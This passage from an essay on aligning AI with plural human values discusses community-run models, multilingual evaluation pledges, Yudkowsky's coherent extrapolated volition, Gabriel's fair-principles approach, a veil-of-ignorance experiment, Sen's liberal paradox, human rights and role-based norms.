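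The cheaper methods adapt a model that someone else built. A community can help design a reward model, but its members then have to reach agreement and update the reward model as their norms change. The community can also put its rules in the prompt, which is cheap but does not override the model's defaults. The models that Agarwal and colleagues trained for five countries came out much alike, and a community that adapts an existing model may likewise end up with one whose values are closer to the original's than to its own. The community also depends on the original developer, who can change the model, raise the price or withdraw it.

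States face a milder version of the same problem. Fortune (2026) quoted a speaker at India's AI summit who called complete technological self-containment "unrealistic for any country". He had an interest in saying this because he was promoting American technology, but few countries make their own advanced chips. Suppliers also have to satisfy several governments at once. A company that adapts a model to Chinese rules may have to disclose the changes when selling it to an American agency.

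Separate models do not settle disputes between people who use different ones. Suppose a Māori fishing community and a neighbouring town each ask their own chatbot how to share a bay. Each chatbot answers according to its own community's values, but the two sides still need a common rule. The same problem arises when a website moderates an argument between members of two communities, or when a couple from different backgrounds ask one assistant about raising their child. Many people also belong to more than one group. Separate models work best for decisions that mostly affect the group itself, such as how an app teaches its language.

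### The New Delhi commitment on languages

Most communities will keep using models made by large companies, so it matters how well those models work for them. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026), they agreed to evaluate their systems on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and to work with local organisations on tests for under-represented ones. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses which systems to test and which tools and benchmarks to use. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reports that, before the next summit in Switzerland, signatories will also publish statistics on how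 people use AI.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the pledge but fear that it will become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Developers often translate tests from English, so a health test may hardly mention tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests, independent researchers to run some of them, and companies to publish the results.

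In *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, Olofsson (2026) makes the more basic criticism that covering a language does not give its speakers control. Companies can add data and raise their benchmark scores while they alone decide how to collect the data, what counts as harmful and whether the system works. She cites a 2026 test of harmful prompts in English and West African languages, in which models' refusal rates sometimes fell by more than half outside English. She wants communities to have authority over how anyone collects, uses and shares their language data.

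The refusal rates are evidence of poor coverage, and a company could lower them without giving speakers any authority over the model. Someone who needs advice in Hausa about tuberculosis would benefit from that, whoever controls the model. But better coverage would not answer the complaint about control, because a company could keep every promise it made in New Delhi with a model trained on recordings that the speakers never agreed to share.

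## Coherent extrapolated volition and fair principles: proposals that do not count present preferences

A community that runs its own model and a company that polls the public both rely on the preferences people have now. Some of those preferences rest on factual mistakes, some are demands about how other people should live, and some belong to people who have learned to expect very little. Several proposals therefore avoid counting present preferences. Some are based on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Others are based on principles that people could accept while still disagreeing about almost everything else.

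### What Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for idealising people's wishes. Yudkowsky asked what goal programmers should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, before they lose the power to correct it.

He starts with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, thinks it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everything that humanity might want. It asks what people would wish for under four conditions:

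- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone with an elaborate plan might find a much simpler one after another week's thought.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
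- They had grown up farther together, since people change by arguing and living with one another and not only by thinking alone.

The AI would model people's minds in enough detail to predict such changes and would track how much to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for a prediction's uncertainty, "muddle" for a person's self-contradictions, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The bereaved daughter might readily agree, at a short distance, that she had wanted comfort rather than a lecture, but at a long distance her extrapolated self might want something she finds incomprehensible today.

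Nobody knows how to build such a system. Yudkowsky called trying to write it as an ordinary computer program "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" and assumed that a capable AI would do the extrapolating. He intended it as an initial dynamic, a first procedure that would work out what humanity would want to replace it with.

### Coherence and the inclusion of everyone alive

A wish is more coherent when more people share it and hold it strongly and clearly, and less coherent when others strongly oppose it. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. But he does not explain how to compare how strongly different people feel, the problem that led Arrow to leave strength of feeling out of his analysis.

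The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it predicts an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good one to stop anyone from destroying it all. Where people's wishes diverge unpredictably, the AI should leave their options open, and if it finds no coherent wishes at all, it should shut down.

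These rules would give minorities considerable power to block, but Yudkowsky weakened them later in the essay. He feared that requiring compromise would make his first design too hard to replace. He therefore suggested that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the whole procedure, and he stopped treating the blocking rules as a necessary part of the starting point.

CEV starts with everyone alive, partly because programmers have no special right to decide humanity's future, and partly because any narrower choice gives those left out a motive to fight over the system. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining that members of al-Qaeda are writing the superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. He asks what he would advise them to do, and what they would advise an atheist American programmer to do. They could not persuade the programmer to consult only Muslims, so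 the best they could ask is that he include everyone, themselves among them. Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow the same advice himself. He also rejects giving extra weight to wise or kind people, because programmers would then pick humanity's leaders by their own idea of wisdom.

Animals and future generations have no vote at the start, although the extrapolated majority could later admit some of them, such as chimpanzees. Their inclusion depends on the goodwill of those already counted, much as American women's right to vote depended on men who could already vote.

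### A minority that still disagrees

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to resolve many conflicts. Some rest on factual errors, which knowledge would correct. He also thought that hatreds would cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while people who love everyone want similar things. This is plausible for two large groups that hate each other about equally, but it fails for a small group that almost everyone dislikes, because the group's dislike of everyone else is too small to cancel the majority's.

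Even without hatred, people may not come to agree as they learn more. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. If Berlin was right that genuine values conflict, people who understood one another perfectly might only see more clearly where they disagree.

If 80% of humanity formed one coherent block and 20% another, the 80% might vote to exclude the 20% or to change them into people like themselves. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility", but he refuses to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic because it would impose his own moral views on everyone, and he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. The only safeguard he considers is a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the system but not edit it.

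He also considers letting each person's extrapolated wishes govern only that person's life. He rejects this as a starting point because a collective procedure could later choose this arrangement, whereas separate individuals could never change the rules that keep them separate. He adds that an infant's own wishes, extrapolated without its parents' hopes for it, might never lead it to grow into an ordinary human being.

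Yudkowsky's modesty about rights is reasonable, but wrongly omitting a right is riskier than wrongly including one. The 80% could repeal a mistaken right if the design allowed some very large majority to do so. If he omits an important right, the 20% may lose their standing, and with it any power to restore the right. His procedure cannot be relied on to correct the majority's errors, although it can correct those of the programmers.

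Later versions of CEV replace the search for agreement with bargaining. In one, each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates negotiate an outcome. If the talks fail, the AI follows the wishes of one person drawn at random. This fallback gives everyone some bargaining power, but Thomas Cederborg objected on the forum LessWrong in 2023 that people who want to hurt others would have the most.

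Suppose, for example, that one delegate in 1,000 represents a zealot who would punish everyone else for heresy. If the talks fail, the others face a 1 in 1,000 chance of that punishment, so they would accept a guaranteed harm up to a thousandth as bad to avoid it. If the zealot wants a punishment ten times worse, they would accept ten times as much harm. A delegate whose client wishes people well, or only wants to be left alone, has no such threat to make. The designers could forbid some harms before the bargaining starts, but that would amount to the list of rights that Yudkowsky declined to write.

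### Principles acceptable to people who disagree

Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the aim should be to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair, rather than to find the true morality and build it into machines. He borrows a premise from the philosopher John Rawls that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live, whatever evidence and arguments they are given. Even a developer who had discovered the moral truth could not prove it to everyone, so building it into AI would impose it on those who were not convinced.

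He reaches this conclusion by examining simpler targets. An AI that follows instructions literally can do damage that nobody wanted. One that follows a person's intentions can help her carry out harmful ones. Preferences inferred from behaviour have three further faults. People choose things that harm them, as addicts do. They have preferences about other people's private lives, and some want others to suffer. And people who have had few opportunities may come to want little, so a system that satisfied their preferences would preserve the injustice that lowered their hopes. Better information would not correct all these faults, since a well-informed person can still be cruel. CEV's third condition is meant to address such cruelty, but it depends on cruel people wishing they were kinder.

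Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. Developers could look for moral beliefs that people already share, and his main example is human rights. They could ask what principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Or they could combine people's views through voting and other methods of social choice. In a later essay, Gabriel argues that AI used in a society's basic institutions must be publicly justifiable and support citizens' rights, and that its effects on the worst-off must be considered.

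In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue against aligning AI with either human intentions or the formula "helpful, honest and harmless". They object that both targets are incomplete when a system deals with several parties. Suppose a landlord's chatbot answers a tenant's question about a broken boiler. The landlord intends to save money, the tenant wants heating, and a neighbour may be at risk from a gas leak. "Helpful" does not specify whom the chatbot should help. Gabriel and Keeling also object that neither target gives the tenant or the neighbour a justification for how the system treats them. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, which must respond to the claims of everyone affected.

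*A Matter of Principle?* leaves room for dispute about how to treat claims of different strengths fairly. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's earlier argument, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two people need one scholarship and the first has a claim twice as strong, a weighted lottery would give her a two-thirds chance and the other person one-third. Always choosing the stronger claim would treat the weaker one as if it did not exist. The lottery resembles random dictatorship, except that the chances depend on the strength of people's claims instead of the number who share a view. People would have to agree on how strong each claim is before running the lottery.

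### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls proposed that people should choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their own wealth, talents, religion or social position. Nobody could then choose principles to favour themselves. He argued that people would choose equal basic liberties and would allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off.

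Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried a small version of this with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom recruited through Prolific.

1. A participant joins a group of four that harvests trees. Each member has a field, and some fields have many more trees than others. The other three members are computer programs, although participants think they are people.
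2. The participant chooses a rule for an AI assistant. It can collect as many trees as possible, which means helping in the richest fields, or it can help the players with the poorest fields.
3. Half of the participants, chosen at random, know their field before they choose. The others choose behind the veil and learn their field afterwards.
4. After the harvest, the researchers assign the participant a new field and ask which rule she would choose for another round.

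The researchers promised a larger bonus for a larger harvest, so the choice seemed to involve real money. They left out the 407 people who misunderstood the rules.

The veil made people more likely to help the worst-off in four of the five studies. Weidinger and colleagues report the effect as odds ratios. The last column below converts these to shares, assuming that half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off.

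| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio | Share behind the veil, if the other share were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 90% |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 72% |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 | 69% |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect | – |

The large studies give better evidence, because the first study's odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. Weidinger and colleagues report that a majority behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. In the fifth study, people behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than those who knew their field, but they were not significantly more likely to choose to help the worst-off. Describing the rules in words, as well as charting their results, may help people act on a concern for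 fairness.

The researchers also checked whether people kept to their choice when a new field gave them a selfish reason to change it. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept to that rule, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. The rule for the largest harvest was less stable, with 29% and 33% of the two groups keeping to it. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference in how often people kept to their choices.

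The gap between 66% and 30% probably exaggerates the veil's effect on people's convictions. The 30% figure comes from people who already knew their own field was poor when they chose to help poor fields. Many presumably chose out of self-interest and switched principles when their position changed. Nobody behind the veil could choose that way, so the two groups already differed before the second question. The second round was also hypothetical, so keeping to a principle cost nobody any money.

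Another possible explanation is risk, since a person who might end up in the worst field may help the worst-off as insurance. Weidinger and colleagues found that mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil in the first study, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and less than 3% for political views. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have cited fairness to justify choices they made for other reasons.

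Philosophers disagree about what a rational person would choose behind the veil. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, recalls the economist John Harsanyi's argument that someone with an equal chance of being anybody should choose the highest average benefit. In the earlier example of the three replies, a person with a 70% chance of belonging to group A would expect a benefit of 0.7 from the secular reply and 0.6 from the cautious one. Someone following Harsanyi would therefore choose the secular reply, which gives group B nothing, while a Rawlsian would choose the cautious reply because its worst outcome is better. Reasoning behind the veil removes bias but leaves open how much to sacrifice for the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing hybrid rules, which people have favoured in other experiments. These rules guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total.

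The experiment's veil also hid less than Rawls's. Participants did not know their fields, but they knew their religion and moral beliefs. To settle the bereaved daughter's question behind a full veil, a believer would have to choose as if she might turn out to be an atheist. She may object that her faith is nothing like an assigned field, and that setting it aside already concedes that it is a private matter. Neuman describes similar objections to Rawls from feminist and communitarian critics. The veil works best for dividing benefits, where people want the same thing but have different amounts of it.

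The researchers acknowledged some of these limits in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023). They called their study "only a part of the puzzle" and hoped for tests with other uses of AI and in more cultures.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Social choice does not require people to ignore who they are. Gabriel doubts that it can settle the matter on its own, partly because of results like Arrow's theorem and partly because maximising preference satisfaction ignores how benefits are distributed. The economist Amartya Sen showed that it can also conflict with people's freedom to run their own lives.

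In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants somebody to read it, and would most enjoy making Prude read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
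| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose that each man has the final say over his own reading and that society follows any preference both men share.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
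3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

The ranking is circular, so every option loses to another. Sen proved more generally that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, always respect unanimous ones, give at least two people the final say over one personal matter each, and still always find an option that no other beats.

One reply is that the two men can make a deal in which Prude reads the book if Lewd promises not to. Both would prefer this outcome, and a right still counts as a right if its holder may trade it away. But someone would have to check that Lewd kept his promise. The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that people should exercise their rights first and society should then choose among the remaining options, so rights would not be part of the ranking. Sen himself questioned unanimity. Both men prefer that Prude read the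 book only because each wants to interfere with the other, and a person who respects other people's freedom may not want his own meddling wishes to count.

Developers face this problem whenever they collect comparisons. An annotator who judges a reply to the bereaved daughter is choosing what someone else will read. If he picks the secular reply, developers cannot tell from the data whether he would want it for himself or thinks that nobody should hear about God from a machine. Adding up such choices gives him a say in how she is comforted. A right to be comforted in terms of one's own faith would take that decision away from him, whatever the majority prefers.

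Such limits are hard to build into a system that learns by maximising a score. Gabriel noted in 2020 that the most promising methods required programmers to specify every limit in advance and even then tended to satisfy them only approximately. Someone also has to decide which limits to set.

### Human rights as a minimum

Gabriel's main candidate is the doctrine of human rights. Some people accept it because they believe life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have helped to prevent suffering. Rawls called this kind of agreement, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons, an overlapping consensus. Gabriel cites scholars who find support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

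Human rights would settle some of the questions that community control leaves open. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage. When the young woman asks her community's chatbot whether she must marry the man her parents chose, it could explain her family's reasons, but to respect the Declaration it would also have to tell her that she may refuse. This right protects her against the majority of her own community as well as against outsiders.

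It would do little for the bereaved daughter, because none of the three replies violates her rights. Gabriel explains that rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave most decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

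The charge of Western bias predates the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked how the proposed declaration could avoid being a statement of Western European and American values. When the United Nations adopted it in 1948, the organisation had only 58 members, and most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule. Forty-eight states voted in favour and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which had objected to the right to change one's religion. Critics add that the Declaration starts from individuals with claims, whereas many traditions start from families, duties or peoples. The First Nations principle that a community collectively owns its data, for example, fits awkwardly with this focus on individuals.

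Defenders of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights answer that its drafters were not all Western. Peng-chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon played leading roles, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings". In 1993, after decolonisation, 171 states reaffirmed human rights at a conference in Vienna. Sen replied to governments that invoked "Asian values" by pointing to Asian traditions of tolerance, and noted that those governments did not speak for their dissidents. Where an idea comes from also does not settle whether it is right. Campaigners against colonial rule invoked rights against the countries that claimed to have invented the idea.

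These answers are strong when the list of protections is short. Hardly any tradition defends torture or slavery today, and the people who would gain most from such protections often have the least power in their own societies. The charge has more force when developers turn rights into detailed rules about speech, religion or family life. Neuman warns that a model whose answers always appeal to rights, inclusion and tolerance may express the outlook of a particular professional class under a claim of neutrality.

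Gabriel describes a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 statements of AI ethics. The statements converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But they disagreed about what the principles meant. The largest share came from private companies, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were under-represented. A minimum set of principles presented as universal would need people from those regions to help decide how it applies.

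### Norms suited to a role

Rights limit what a system may do to satisfy preferences, but preferences can still guide it within those limits. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be the target of alignment at all. They criticise three assumptions they find throughout the field: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational people act to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and that AI should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people.

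They object to the first assumption because a ranking leaves out what makes a value matter. Someone may reject a reply because it is cruel, dishonest or disrespectful to the dead, but the data record only that she chose the other one. If a model learned her reasons, it could apply them to a new case instead of guessing from her choices. Using a single ranking also means assuming that people can always compare their values, which Berlin denied. On rationality, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational person need not maximise anything, and that the standard theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable to begin with.

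They propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate. People already judge one another by such norms. A good doctor does not prescribe antibiotics for a virus just because the patient wants them, and a good teacher does not give every pupil the mark he wants. Patients and parents can know the standards for these roles in advance and appeal to them.

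Under this approach, the right reply to the bereaved daughter depends on what the chatbot is for. A church's assistant may speak of God, since the people who use it expect that. A hospital's assistant might find out what the family believes, as a good chaplain would. Nobody has to decide which reply is best for every chatbot, and a minority can have systems that serve its purposes as long as they do not harm others.

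The proposal is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because its role is new and has no settled norms, and it may act as tutor, lawyer and friend in one afternoon. Existing roles can also be unjust. Many societies had clear norms for the role of wife, but women had little say in setting them. Negotiation is supposed to prevent this, but the parties will negotiate from their present preferences, and the more powerful ones will be better represented. Preferences therefore still matter as evidence of which norms people can accept. This is a more modest use of preferences than maximising them, and it allows the parties to ask for reasons.

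### The same question one level up

One objection to all of these proposals is that they only shift the disagreement from values to design choices. Someone must decide how far to extrapolate people's wishes, what a veil of ignorance should hide, which rights belong on the list and who has a stake in a role, and people who cannot agree on values may not agree on these choices either. Gabriel makes the same objection to methods that learn morality from examples, because someone still has to choose the examples.

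Applying the principles also requires judgment. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of preference data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls the resulting freedom "alignment discretion" and argues that annotators have too much of it with too little scrutiny. Two annotators who both want a medical chatbot to be truthful and to avoid frightening patients may pick different answers because they rank those aims differently. Razeghi adds that some of these judgments appear only in the answers a model gives once it is in use, so tests on a fixed set of texts can miss them.

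Yudkowsky concedes the main point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He replies that programmers can at least make it in a way they would accept from their worst opponents. He would also allow them only about three attempts, because someone who keeps adjusting the procedure until it gives an answer he likes is choosing the answer himself. Asking what programmers would accept from their opponents is a good test for obvious favouritism, but it cannot be used to choose between procedures that are all impartial, such as Harsanyi's and Rawls's.

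Rawlsians reply that people who disagree about how to live may disagree less about how to make decisions together. A believer and an atheist can both accept, each for their own reasons, that neither should control the other's chatbot. Losing under a procedure one accepts is also different from having no say. Both points have merit, but agreement on a procedure can be as shallow as the public's agreement that an AI should be "fair and impartial". According to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, a summary of a 2025 paper by the philosophy lab MINT, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to give morally controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. A fairer way of choosing principles would help with legitimacy only if people actually took part in it, and they take no part when a company works out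 by itself what they would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance.

Since some choice has to come first, it matters whether the people affected can find out about it and change it. Published principles make this easier than extrapolated wishes do. A user who reads that a chatbot may not advise against leaving a religion can dispute the rule, show where it does harm and ask who approved it. If the developer tells her instead that she would want the rule if she were wiser, nothing she says can count as evidence against it, because her disagreement is taken to show that she is not yet wise enough. Yudkowsky saw this danger in ordinary life and wrote that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, "that settles it". He made an exception for a superintelligence because he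 thought the usual precautions would not be enough. For the chatbots that people use now, his rule for friends is safer.
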